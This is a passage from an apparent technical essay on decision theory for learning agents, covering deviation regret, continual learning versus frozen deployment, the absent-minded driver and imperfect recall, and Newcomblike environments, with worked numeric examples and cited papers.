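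To apply it, one chooses a deviation φ, which is a systematic change to the policies that the agent selects. One example is "whatever policy you selected, use 'always left' instead". Let G_t be the discounted reward over the next H steps or so, starting at time t:

G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + … + γ^H r_{t+H}.

The deviation regret after T steps is the average amount by which the deviation would have raised this reward:

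ρ(φ) = (1/T) Σₜ ( E[G_t | φ(σ), h_t] − E[G_t | σ, h_t] ).

The sum runs over times 1 to T, and h_t is the agent's actual history up to time t. Under φ(σ), the agent keeps its learning rule but applies the deviation φ to every policy the rule selects. An agent is hindsight rational with respect to a set of deviations if its regret for each of them approaches zero in every environment.

With a discount of 0.9 and a long horizon H, "always left" has an expected discounted reward of 8 on the original machine, while the win-stay, lose-shift learner averages 7. Its regret for not using "always left" is therefore 1 and never shrinks, so the learner never stops learning relative to the basis but isn't hindsight rational. Its regret for not using "always right" is 4 − 7 = −3, so that deviation would have lowered its reward. On the machine whose better lever changes sides, either fixed choice averages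 about 6, and the learner has no positive regret for not using either one.

Nobody can observe what a deviation would have earned, but Bowling and Elelimy argue that an agent that randomises enough can estimate it from its own record, by giving more weight to actions that the deviation would have made more likely. Win-stay, lose-shift cannot use this method, because it never pulls the left lever while its bit is set to right.

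A more serious objection is that we can't rank agents by their deviation regret, because they encounter different situations. Suppose an agent's first move locks it in a room where no lever gives a reward. Its regret is zero from then on, because no deviation could earn anything there. Another agent might stay outside and earn a reward of 0.7 per pull, but have positive regret. Nobody would prefer the locked-in agent, even though its regret is lower.

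Bowling and Elelimy call this a fair objection. They doubt that their standard can yield an intuitive ranking of all agents, though they think a partial ranking may be possible. Policy regret also counts how a deviation would have changed the situations the agent encountered. It would allow such comparisons, but it depends on outcomes that the agent never observes. They recommend hindsight rationality for judging whether an agent adapts effectively, and accept that leaderboards may still need expected reward. This is a substantial concession, since a designer usually has to choose between agents.

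### Worlds bigger than the agent

The lever whose better side changes at random clearly calls for continual learning, because the environment really is unpredictable. The big world hypothesis is that even an environment with fixed rules can require continual learning, because the real world is far more complex than an agent can represent. Such a world seems to the agent to keep changing unpredictably.

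Suppose the lever machine instead follows a fixed cycle in which the left lever is better for 1,000 pulls, then the right for 1,000. An agent that knows the cycle and has 11 bits of memory can count its 2,000 steps, always pull the better lever and average 0.8. An agent with one bit can't keep count. It averages 0.6 if it always pulls the same lever, but about 0.7 if it uses its bit for win-stay, lose-shift. On the same machine, only the agent with less memory benefits from continuing to respond to payoffs.

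Many formal versions of the hypothesis explicitly limit the agent in this way. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) object in *The World Is Bigger!* that such limits can be ad hoc and may reduce the benefit of giving an agent more capacity. They instead consider an agent that is part of its environment, and in their setting this constrains the agent whatever its capacity. If they are right, a larger memory would not remove the need to keep learning.

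Experiments on continual learning are hard to interpret because the results can depend on how the algorithms were tuned. Mesbahi and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Lifetime Tuning Is Incompatible with Continual Reinforcement Learning*, examine the common practice of choosing an algorithm's settings by trying them over the agent's entire lifetime. All the algorithms they compared did equally well under this practice, but recent continual algorithms outperformed standard ones when tuning was limited to a fraction of the lifetime. Nobody can test settings over a deployed agent's whole lifetime before deploying it, so the restricted test seems closer to actual use.

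Bowling and Elelimy also call for test environments that do not reset. In *Forager*, Tang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) offer a lightweight one for agents that see only part of a big world. They note that most earlier experiments focused on whether agents lose the ability to learn, often in one-off setups with a hidden change added.

### Training an agent and then freezing it

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned before its matches and played with a fixed policy. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) calls this practice "train-then-fix" and argues that it is often a mistake. The claim covers agents that are too limited to find an optimal policy but still receive a reliable reward signal once deployed. It doesn't cover a checkers program that already plays perfectly, since learning could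 not improve it.

They expect a frozen policy to get worse for several reasons. The agent's own actions can change its environment, as when a recommendation system changes its users' tastes. The environment can also change by itself, or the designers may revise the goal. The agent will also meet situations that never came up in training. In their simulation of a pendulum whose joint slowly rusts, a frozen policy eventually failed while a continual learner maintained its performance.

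They also describe two commercial systems. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, handles more than 400 million requests a day. Its developers collect feedback and release an updated model every 1.5 to 2 hours. Behdin and colleagues report that it showed 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Lyft, a ride-hailing company, introduced a system in 2021 that keeps learning how to match drivers with riders. The company credits it with over $30 million a year in extra revenue.

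These cases show that continual learning can work at scale. They are weaker evidence that it is better than freezing, because the reported gains may partly come from better training methods. Separating the two effects would require freezing a copy of the new system and comparing it with the one that keeps learning.

The case for freezing is strongest when the environment is stable. On the original lever machine, win-stay, lose-shift keeps losing reward by leaving the left lever after each failure, while an agent that identifies the left lever as better and then stops learning does not. Freezing also protects an agent from bad feedback. If a broken sensor reports every pull as a failure, win-stay, lose-shift alternates between the levers and earns 0.6, while the frozen agent still earns 0.8. Behdin and colleagues accept that their argument requires a reliable reward signal.

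Safety is another reason to freeze. Engineers can test a fixed policy extensively, list its failures and estimate the limits of its performance before anyone relies on it. The developers of the Lyft system wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and they ran extensive experiments before releasing it worldwide. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy can become unsafe as the world changes, and that human attempts to repair it have their own risks. This shows that freezing isn't automatically safe, but not that continued learning is safer. That would depend on how fast the world changes and how well engineers can monitor what the agent learns.

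Freezing an agent and retraining it at intervals is a compromise between freezing it permanently and letting it learn continually. Suppose the better lever changes sides with probability 0.001 per pull, and each retraining finds the better lever without losing any reward. A frozen agent then averages 0.73 per pull if its operators retrain it every 500 pulls and 0.69 if they retrain it every 1,000. It beats win-stay, lose-shift if they retrain it more often than about every 800 pulls, but it would need more frequent retraining to beat a better continual learner.

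Behdin and colleagues grant that periodic retraining can count as a learning rule. They object that people outside the agent usually decide when and how to retrain it, rather than the agent deciding from its own experience. The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as part of the agent. Each release of Cursor Tab is a frozen policy for an hour or two, but the company's whole system of models, servers and engineers continues to learn.

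## Choosing a policy when memory is lost

An agent can also lose what it has learned. Suppose someone erases the win-stay, lose-shift learner's bit before every pull. An observer can still describe the agent by a history-based policy, "pull left with probability q after every history". But the agent can no longer follow the policy "repeat the last lever if it gave a reward", because it must act the same way in all situations it cannot tell apart. Every pull now looks the same to it, so its designer can choose only the value of q.

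In game theory, an information set is a set of situations that a decision maker cannot tell apart. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, require a policy to give one action, or one set of action probabilities, for each information set. Their decision makers may forget a fact they learned, a choice they made, or that they have faced the same decision before ("absentmindedness"). They may not use notes or other external aids, since these would amount to extra memory.

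Designers sometimes have good reasons to build agents that forget. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) mentions a driving assistant that takes over when a human makes a major error but is not allowed to store information about that person. It also describes a recommendation system that runs on many phones, which cannot communicate during the day. The designer wants to learn what users like, so the phones should not all show the same content. But they all have the same information, so they can differ only by choosing at random.

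### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's main example is a man in a bar, planning his drive home. He lives off the second exit of the highway, and getting home is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both exits, he can't turn back and spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look identical, and at each one he can't remember whether he has already passed one.

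A plan to exit gives him 0, and a plan to continue gives him 1. No deterministic plan gets him home, because he would have to act differently at two exits he can't tell apart. Suppose instead that he continues with probability p, choosing afresh at each exit. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

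The driver does better by making a new random choice at each exit than by tossing one coin in the bar and following it all night. With a single toss, he either leaves at the first exit or passes both, so the plan is worth at most 1. Kuhn's theorem, which makes randomising once in advance equivalent to randomising at each choice for players with perfect recall, therefore fails here. In the earlier example of two pulls, by contrast, a single toss could do something that separate tosses could not.

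A computer program that restores its whole memory before each exit, including the seed of its random number generator, will draw the same number both times and behave like the driver with one coin. To follow the better plan, it needs randomness that the reset does not repeat.

Randomising can raise the best expected payoff only for an absentminded agent, meaning one that can meet the same information set more than once in a single play. Piccione and Rubinstein credit the proof to a 1957 paper by Isbell. If an agent meets each information set at most once, its expected payoff is linear in the action probabilities there, so some single action is at least as good as any mixture. For an absentminded agent, the payoff can include a probability multiplied by itself, as in 4p − 3p², and the best p may lie between 0 and 1. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*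 (2026) assumes that players always know how many actions have been taken, and notes that this rules out absentmindedness.

### A reason to change the plan

Suppose the driver makes the trip 900 times with p = 2/3. He reaches the first exit 900 times and the second 600 times. Of his 1,500 arrivals, 900 are at the first exit, so whenever he arrives at an exit, it seems natural for him to believe with probability 3/5 that it is the first.

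He now reconsiders p. If he is at the first exit, a new value of p is worth 4p − 3p², as before. If he is at the second, it is worth 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. His expected payoff is

(3/5)(4p − 3p²) + (2/5)(4 − 3p),

which is highest at p = 1/3. By this calculation the new policy is worth 1.8 and the old one only 1.6. The driver has learned nothing unexpected, because he knew in the bar that he would reach an exit, and his preferences are the same. Yet he now wants to continue half as often as he planned.

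If he acts on this conclusion at every exit, his average payoff falls from 4/3 to 1. The calculation gives the right gain for a driver who switches policy at one arrival, picked at random from the 1,500, and keeps the new policy for the rest of that trip. But the driver in this problem reasons the same way at every exit, so he would already have switched at the first. He would then reach the second exit on only 300 trips, and his belief of 3/5 would be wrong.

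With p = 1/3, the correct belief is 3/4, and the same calculation then gives p = 1/2. Repeating it leads to p = 4/9, the only policy it leaves unchanged. Piccione and Rubinstein call this policy time consistent. Its expected payoff is about 1.19, less than that of the plan the driver made in the bar.

### Changing only the present choice

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) reply that the example contains no paradox. They argue that the driver at one exit controls only what he does there, so he should treat his behaviour at the other exit as fixed at p = 2/3.

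Exiting now is worth 4 if he is at the second exit and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is (2/5) × 4 = 1.6. If he continues at the first exit, he will leave at the second with probability 1/3, so continuing there is worth (1/3) × 4 + (2/3) × 1 = 2. Continuing at the second is worth 1. The expected value of continuing now is (3/5) × 2 + (2/5) × 1 = 1.6. The driver can't gain by departing from his plan, and no other value of p makes the two choices equal. In a companion note, *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann and his co-authors say that this holds in general: the best decision at the planning stage is also optimal when the time comes to act.

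This removes the conflict, but it gives the driver no reason at the exit to choose p = 2/3 over any other value. Even exiting every time, which would earn him 0, looks just as good from there, so he has to remember the plan he made in the bar.

The reply also depends on the driver being able to randomise. If he can't, his best plan is to continue, and he is equally likely to be at either exit when he arrives at one. Exiting just this once is then worth 2 and continuing is worth 1, so he wants to abandon the plan even though he is changing only his present choice. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, a response to several papers on their example, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) report that Aumann and his co-authors find this version not particularly interesting. Piccione and Rubinstein think it shows the paradox at full strength, since a rational person might have no way to randomise.

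They also question why the driver should assume that changing his choice at one exit wouldn't change it at the other. If he decides to leave at one exit, that seems to be evidence that he would also leave at the other, where he has the same information and reasons in the same way. The LessWrong page *absent minded driver dilemma* points out that the two choices are correlated only because he forgets, with no outside predictor as in Newcomb-like problems.

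### Matching beliefs to a decision theory

The dispute is partly about whether the driver, when choosing at one exit, should treat his behaviour at the other as fixed. Under causal decision theory he should, because his present choice does not cause that behaviour. Under evidential decision theory, his choice at one exit is evidence that he makes the same choice at the other, so he should compare policies that he would follow at both.

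Each theory also needs a way to assign probabilities to the driver's location. One way is to count arrivals, which gave the belief of 3/5. The other is to count trips and divide each trip equally among its arrivals. With p = 2/3, 300 of the 900 trips end at the first exit and count fully toward it, while the other 600 count half, which gives a belief of 600/900, or 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein define both methods and don't take a firm view on which is right. Later writers call them generalized thirding and generalized double halving, after the answers the methods give in the Sleeping Beauty problem.

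In the Sleeping Beauty problem, a fair coin determines whether a woman wakes once or twice, and she can't remember an earlier waking. On waking, she should give the single-waking outcome a probability of 1/3 if she counts wakings, and 1/2 if she counts coin tosses. Tewolde and his co-authors write that it has only recently become clear how to combine such beliefs with a decision theory, citing Briggs (2010) and Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) among others. Causal decision theory pairs with counting wakings, and evidential decision theory with counting tosses.

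The table shows the policies the driver would keep under each combination. In the rows where a change affects both exits, he recalculates his beliefs for each policy he considers.

| What a change affects | What his beliefs count | Probability of continuing | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| This exit only | Arrivals | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| This exit only | Trips | 0.74 | 1.32 |
| Both exits | Trips | 0.67 | 1.33 |
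| Both exits | Arrivals | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| This exit and any later one | Arrivals | 0.44 | 1.19 |

Only the two matched pairs recover the best plan. The evidential pair does so because counting trips gives a policy the same value at an exit as in the bar, 4p − 3p². It therefore also works for a driver who can't randomise and so compares a value of 1 for continuing with 0 for exiting.

An agent can lose money if its way of counting doesn't match its decision theory. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a bet equivalent to this one. A coin determines whether a road has one exit or two, and a driver always continues. At every exit, someone offers him a bet that pays 1.1 if the road has one exit and costs 1 if it has two. A driver who counts trips and treats each bet as a separate choice expects to gain 0.05, so he accepts. But he accepts twice on the longer road, so he loses 0.45 per trip on average.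 Piccione and Rubinstein present this as a problem for counting trips, but an evidential driver who counts trips would avoid the loss because he knows that accepting once means accepting every time. A causal driver who counts arrivals would also refuse.

The two matched pairs are not equivalent. In another response to the paradox, Grove and Halpern observe that the driver values his plan at 4/3 in the bar but at 1.6 at an exit, because trips that pass through both exits then count twice. Suppose a passer-by at each exit offers the driver 1.5 to end the trip there. A causal driver who plans to refuse compares 1.5 for accepting with 1.6 for carrying on, so he keeps refusing and averages 4/3. If he accepted at every exit, he would get 1.5 on every trip. An evidential driver compares 1.5 with 4/3 and accepts. A causal driver who plans to accept also has no reason to change, so causal reasoning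 allows both the better policy and the worse one.

Evaluating whole policies in advance requires no beliefs about the agent's location, but it assumes that there is a planning stage and that the agent will carry out the plan. Halpern and Pass take this approach to games in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, where players choose their strategies before the game starts and are committed to them. Piccione and Rubinstein themselves call commitment to the best advance plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior". Both assumptions seem reasonable for an agent that a designer programs once and then runs, but they are harder to defend for an agent that works out what to do only when it reaches an exit.

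### Who controls the later choice

An agent can also want to abandon its plan without absentmindedness. Suppose an agent sees the result of a fair coin and can either stop and take 2 or go on. If it goes on, it forgets the result and has to guess it. A correct guess pays 3 for heads and 4 for tails, and a wrong guess pays nothing. The best plan is to stop after heads, go on after tails and guess tails, which pays 3 on average. But when the agent sees heads, it would rather go on and guess heads, which pays 3 instead of 2.

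The agent can do this only if its decision now can change its later guess. According to Piccione and Rubinstein's summary, Battigalli holds that the decision can't change the guess, because the agent making the guess can't observe that an earlier self departed from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that an agent may be able to pass on an order without passing on the information behind it. For example, an officer who can't describe the enemy's position to the artillery may still be able to tell them whether to fire.

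An agent that can send itself the instruction "guess heads" averages 3.5 in this task. But the instruction is one bit of memory, so the agent is solving an easier problem. We therefore need to know what an agent can pass on to its later selves before we call its plan inconsistent.

### Equilibria among successive selves

If the best policy is hard to find, one might settle for a policy that the agent has no reason to change at any single decision point. Economists describe this as an equilibrium among the agent's successive selves, where each self takes the behaviour at other information sets as given. For an absentminded agent, the causal version of this equilibrium also holds fixed the choices at other visits to the same information set, while the evidential version changes the choice at all of them together.

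In problems with one decision maker, the best policy is always an evidential equilibrium, and every evidential equilibrium is also a causal one. Tewolde and his co-authors attribute this result to Oesterheld and Conitzer. An example from their 2023 paper shows that the converses are false. An agent chooses L, C or R. After L, it faces the same choice again without knowing that it has already chosen. After R, it chooses X or Y. The sequence "L, R, X" gives a utility of 5, "R, Y" gives 1, and every other sequence gives 0.

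The policy of choosing C, and X if the agent ever gets that far, earns nothing. It is still a causal equilibrium, because getting the 5 requires both L and R, and no single change provides both. It is not an evidential equilibrium, because an evidential agent would consider mixing L and R at every visit. The policy "R, then Y" earns 1 and is an evidential equilibrium, since R and Y are each the best choice given the other. The best policy chooses L and R with probability 1/2 each and then X, which earns 5/4.

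Equilibria can be much worse than this. In the earlier task that paid 1 for "left, left" and 2 for "right, right", "left, left" is an equilibrium for an agent that forgets its first move. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a problem with these payoffs and points out that "left, left" remains an equilibrium however large the 2 is made. An agent whose selves agree can therefore still perform badly.

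### How hard it is to find a good policy

A computer can find the best policy for a single decision maker with perfect recall in time polynomial in the size of the decision tree, but the problem is NP-hard when recall is imperfect. One of the proofs in the 2023 paper starts from a logical formula whose clauses each name three variables and are satisfied by some combinations of true and false. A clause is drawn at random, and the agent must assign true or false to each of the clause's variables, one at a time. When it faces a variable, it doesn't know which clause was drawn or what it answered before. It earns 1 if its answers satisfy the clause.

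An agent that could see the clause and remember its answers would always earn 1, because any single clause is easy to satisfy. The forgetful agent has to give each variable the same value in every clause where it occurs, so it can be sure of earning 1 only if one assignment satisfies the entire formula. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is NP-hard. The agent in this proof is not absentminded, so ordinary forgetting is enough to make choosing a policy hard.

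More generally, the expected payoff is a polynomial in the action probabilities, like 4p − 3p² for the driver. Tewolde and his co-authors show that any polynomial can be turned into a decision problem of this kind, so finding the best policy is as hard as maximising polynomials. The two kinds of equilibrium correspond to weaker kinds of maximum, as the table shows for problems with one decision maker. Modest precision means the running time may grow with 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error, while high precision means it may grow only with the number of digits in ε.

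| Goal | What it means for the polynomial | Modest precision | High precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy | Highest value overall | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Evidential equilibrium | Highest value at each information set, with the others fixed | Polynomial time* | PLS-complete* |
| Causal equilibrium | No small change gives a first-order gain | Polynomial time | CLS-complete |

*If the number of actions at each information set has a fixed limit.

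PLS and CLS are classes of search problems that always have a solution. Repeated local improvements can find one, though this may take a very long time. CLS lies inside PLS, and researchers believe it is strictly smaller. The row for the best policy is about whether any policy reaches a given target. Deciding this remains NP-hard even if the answer may be off by a constant just under an eighth of the range of payoffs. Without a limit on the number of actions, finding an evidential equilibrium is also hard at modest precision, under standard assumptions.

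Gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the probabilities in the direction that raises the payoff fastest, is therefore a reasonable way for a designer to find a causal equilibrium. But finding an equilibrium of either kind that also reaches a given payoff is NP-hard. Tewolde and colleagues ask whether their results make causal reasoning more suitable for agents with limited computing power. Causal equilibria are easier to find, but this seems a weak reason to recommend causal reasoning, since they are easier to find partly because they include bad policies that evidential reasoning would reject.

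Forgetting causes further trouble when there are other players. In one of their examples, a footballer taking a penalty chooses left or right twice and forgets the first choice before making the second. The shot can succeed only if both choices agree and the goalkeeper jumps the other way. If the footballer favours one side, the goalkeeper will jump there. If she randomises evenly at each choice, her two choices differ half the time, and she would do better by always choosing the same side. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither player wants to depart from. Deciding whether a game with forgetful players has one is, in general, even harder than NP. Causal equilibria, however, exist in every finite game, as Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) showed in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*.

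These are worst-case results, and some problems are much easier. The driver's payoff curve has a single peak, so his only causal equilibrium is also his best policy. The same holds for any single decision maker whose payoff polynomial is concave, meaning it never curves upwards. But *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025) proves that checking for concavity is hard in games with imperfect recall.

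Another approach is to look for kinds of forgetting that are easier to handle. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) studies games with A-loss recall, in which, roughly, everything a player forgets can be traced to forgetting its own past actions. Polynomial-time methods exist for a single player with A-loss recall. The paper shows how to transform any game without absentmindedness into an equivalent one with A-loss recall, and identifies a larger class of games that can be solved in polynomial time. The transformation can't always be efficient, because that would give a fast solution to an NP-hard problem. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) instead provides algorithms and benchmarks for problems where forgetting is unavoidable, including problems with absentmindedness.

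A designer may also be able to give the agent more memory. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) finds that a player's gain from perfect recall has no upper limit in general. It also examines how best to allocate memory when a player can have only some of it. With one bit of memory to record whether he has passed an exit, the absent-minded driver can raise his payoff from 4/3 to 4.

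## When the environment or other agents respond to the policy

The highway stays the same whatever plan the absent-minded driver chooses. But other drivers, customers and competitors often know how an agent tends to act, and respond to that as well as to its actions. This violates the last of the four premises behind the fixed rule over histories, that the environment responds only to the agent's actions.

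*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that decides at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same every day, and the results will probably favour careful driving. If the manufacturer then makes every car careful, other drivers learn that they can cut in front. Journeys take longer and some of the safety benefit disappears. The experiment correctly measured the effect of careful actions, but not the effect of a policy that other people know to be careful.

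Bell and colleagues model such cases as Newcomblike decision processes, which are MDPs whose transition probabilities and rewards may depend on the agent's memoryless policy as well as on the state and action.

The name comes from Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take an opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take a transparent box as well. In one of their versions, the transparent box always holds 5. A predictor reads the agent's policy and puts 10 in the opaque box with probability p, the agent's own probability of one-boxing. One-boxing therefore pays 10p on average and taking both pays 10p + 5, so the policy is worth

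p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

For any given p, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. Yet the best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10, while always taking both earns 5.

### Which rule the predictor reads

If the agent learns, the predictor might read either its current action rule or its learning rule. Suppose an agent plays 1,000 rounds with these boxes. It one-boxes for the first 100 rounds, and its learning rule then makes it take both boxes for the remaining 900, whatever it has found in them. The predictor fills the opaque box if the rule it reads mostly leads to one-boxing.

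| What the predictor reads | Opaque box | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| The action rule at the start | Always full | 14.5 |
| The present action rule, in every round | Full for 100 rounds, then empty | 5.5 |
| The learning rule, before the start | Always empty | 4.5 |

The agent takes the same 1,000 actions in each case. If the predictor reads only the starting action rule, a designer should build an agent that starts as a one-boxer and switches as soon as it can. In the other two cases, the designer should build one that keeps one-boxing and earns 10. When the predictor reads the learning rule, it responds to the fixed rule over histories, so later learning cannot fill the box. The model of Bell and colleagues is closest to the middle row, because its reward depends on the agent's current action probabilities.

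### Why value learners settle only on ratifiable policies

A value-based learner, such as a Q-learner, estimates the value of each action and favours the highest. Suppose such a learner settled on a policy of taking one box with some probability p above zero in Newcomb's problem, while it kept trying both actions. It would eventually learn that taking both boxes yields 5 more, and it would move away from that policy. It can therefore settle only on taking both boxes.

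Bell and colleagues call a policy strongly ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest expected reward given that the agent has that policy. The term comes from a doctrine in decision theory that, roughly, a decision is rational only if the acts it selects are best given that decision. Always taking both boxes is the only strongly ratifiable policy in Newcomb's problem.

If the agent stops exploring, a weaker condition applies. The actions that the policy takes must all have the same value, but untried actions may be better. One-boxing meets this condition, so an agent that stops exploring early enough could settle on it. Sometimes the best policy fails even the weaker condition. Suppose the reward for the first of two actions is 1 higher than for the second, but both rewards are reduced by 100(x − 1/2)², where x is the probability of taking the first. The best policy has x = 0.505,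 so it takes both actions even though their values differ.

The table lists the main theorems. The last three cover problems with a single state in which only immediate reward counts, and agents whose probability of taking a highest-valued action approaches 1. An action is "frequent" if its long-run share of choices is above zero.

| Assumptions | Result of Bell and colleagues |
|---|---|
| The agent ends up choosing only highest-valued actions, and if its policy converges, its estimates converge to the true values under that policy | Any limit policy is strongly ratifiable in the states the agent visits infinitely often |
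| The same, but with accurate estimates only for actions the agent keeps trying | Any limit policy meets the weaker condition in those states |
| Rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy | A strongly ratifiable policy exists |
| A specially built problem with three actions; endless exploration; equal learning rates for all actions; tiny differences in estimated value eventually cause much larger differences in probability | The policy almost surely never converges |
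| The action frequencies converge | The frequent actions are all equally good when each is the agent's whole policy |
| The same, with more than one frequent action | While the agent's policy is one frequent action, some other action looks at least as good |
| The same as the fifth row, and the agent tries a rare action infinitely often, nearly always while its policy is close to a single frequent action | The rare action looks no better than the frequent ones under at least one of those policies, or is worse than them as a whole policy |

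An agent may be unable to reach a ratifiable policy even when one exists. In Death in Damascus, Death reads the agent's policy and goes to Damascus or Aleppo with the same probabilities as the agent. The agent earns 10 if they are in different cities and 0 otherwise. Choosing each city with probability 1/2 is the best policy and the only strongly ratifiable one, and it earns 5 on average. An ε-greedy agent takes its highest-valued action except when it occasionally explores, so it never chooses the two cities with equal probability and therefore never converges.

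Such an agent might still divide its time equally between the cities. But at any moment Death can see which city the agent is almost certain to choose, so the agent earns close to 0. In an ordinary MDP, two policies earn the same reward if they take each action in each state with the same frequency, which is why a memoryless policy could replace one with memory. Here the agent chooses each city as often as the best policy does but earns less.

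Agents whose probability of choosing an action rises smoothly with its estimated value can do better. Bell and colleagues tested them on a version in which meeting Death in Aleppo still pays 5. If q is the probability of going to Aleppo, the expected reward is 20q − 15q², five times the absent-minded driver's 4p − 3p², so the best probability is again 2/3. The agents reliably learned it as long as the randomness in their choices shrank slowly enough.

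Even the action frequencies may never settle. Bell and colleagues consider rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays each move with the same probability as the agent, where a win gives a reward of 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. While the agent mostly plays rock, so does the opponent, and paper looks best. Once the agent switches to paper, scissors looks best. In five runs with ε = 0.01, the agent kept cycling through the moves, and each phase tended to last longer than the one before. If every phase lasted exactly twice as long as the last, the share of rock among all moves so far would keep swinging between 4/7 and 1/7. Bell and colleagues believe the frequencies never converge in this game, but they have not proved it.

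### Agents that compare whole policies

One remedy is to estimate the value of whole policies instead of single actions. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners of this kind converge to the best of the policies they consider. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that compares policies by their worst-case expected reward. It uses infra-Bayesianism, a theory of decisions under two kinds of uncertainty. The agent assigns probabilities to some possibilities and averages over them, but leaves others unweighted and assumes the worst of them. At each step, it computes the worst-case expected reward of every policy on a fixed list, picks the best policy and draws an action from it.

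They tested it on a version of Newcomb's problem with 1 in the transparent box and either 10 or 0 in the opaque one. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, a predictor of accuracy α predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). Raising p by a small amount δ therefore increases the expected reward from the opaque box by 10(2α − 1)δ and reduces that from the transparent box by δ. These changes cancel at α = 0.55. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent correctly one-boxed above this accuracy and took both boxes below it.

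But the researchers gave the agent the full payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no unknowns to assume the worst about. Any agent that ranked policies by expected reward would have made the same choices. The result supports comparing whole policies, but provides little evidence about the worst-case rule.

Their other experiments do test that rule, on levers that don't respond to the policy. One lever gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In "risky" worlds, the better lever also occasionally subtracts 1,000 from the reward. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign one. Regret in the table is the expected reward lost compared with the best policy for an agent that knows the true world.

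| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does much better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. When nearly all worlds are safe, its caution loses as much reward as 99 pulls of the worse lever.

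### A learning rule is one strategy of a repeated game

When two learners play each other repeatedly, each faces an opponent whose behaviour keeps changing. But a strategy in a repeated game is a rule that maps histories to actions, and a learning rule is one such strategy.

Suppose two win-stay, lose-shift players repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Both players count 3 or 5 as a success. If one starts by defecting and the other by cooperating, the defector stays and the cooperator switches, so both defect in the second round. Both then fail and switch, and they cooperate from the third round on. Each player sees the other's actions change, but their rules stay fixed, so a table with four rows, one for each pair of actions, gives the pair's next actions in every round.

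*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) applies this idea to any number of players. It combines the game with the policies of every agent except one to form an ordinary environment for that agent, called its subjective environment. This environment may depend on the whole history, but it responds only to the agent's actions, as long as the other players know nothing else about the agent.

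The drivers around the careful cars have met other cars of the same type, so they respond to any one car's policy before that car has done anything. If we count the whole fleet as a single agent, though, they are responding to its past actions.

### The grain of truth problem

If the opponent follows a fixed rule over histories, an agent can try to learn it. A Bayesian player starts with a prior over the rules its opponent might follow, updates it during play and chooses the best response to its current beliefs. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that play converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium if every player does this in a known repeated game and gives positive probability to the rules the others really follow (the "grain of truth" condition).

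This condition is hard to meet because the opponent is also a Bayesian player, so the set of rules that players consider possible has to include the best responses to beliefs about that same set. Leike and colleagues describe a small set that does. Most of its rules cooperate until a given round or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. The remaining rule has no given round and defects forever only after the other player defects. Whatever prior a player has over these rules, its best response is one of them. But if we add tit-for-tat, the best response is no longer in the set.

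*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why adding the missing rule doesn't solve the problem. If player 2 adds player 1's rule to the set it considers, its beliefs change, and its best response may change too. Player 1 may then have to add this new response to its own set, which can change player 1's rule again. The players need a set that already contains every rule this process would add.

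Leike and colleagues construct one with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that takes a program and a number p and reports whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The program can call the oracle too, which could lead to a contradiction. For example, a program could query whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random when the probability is exactly p. Here it answers yes half the time, so the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half and neither answer is wrong.

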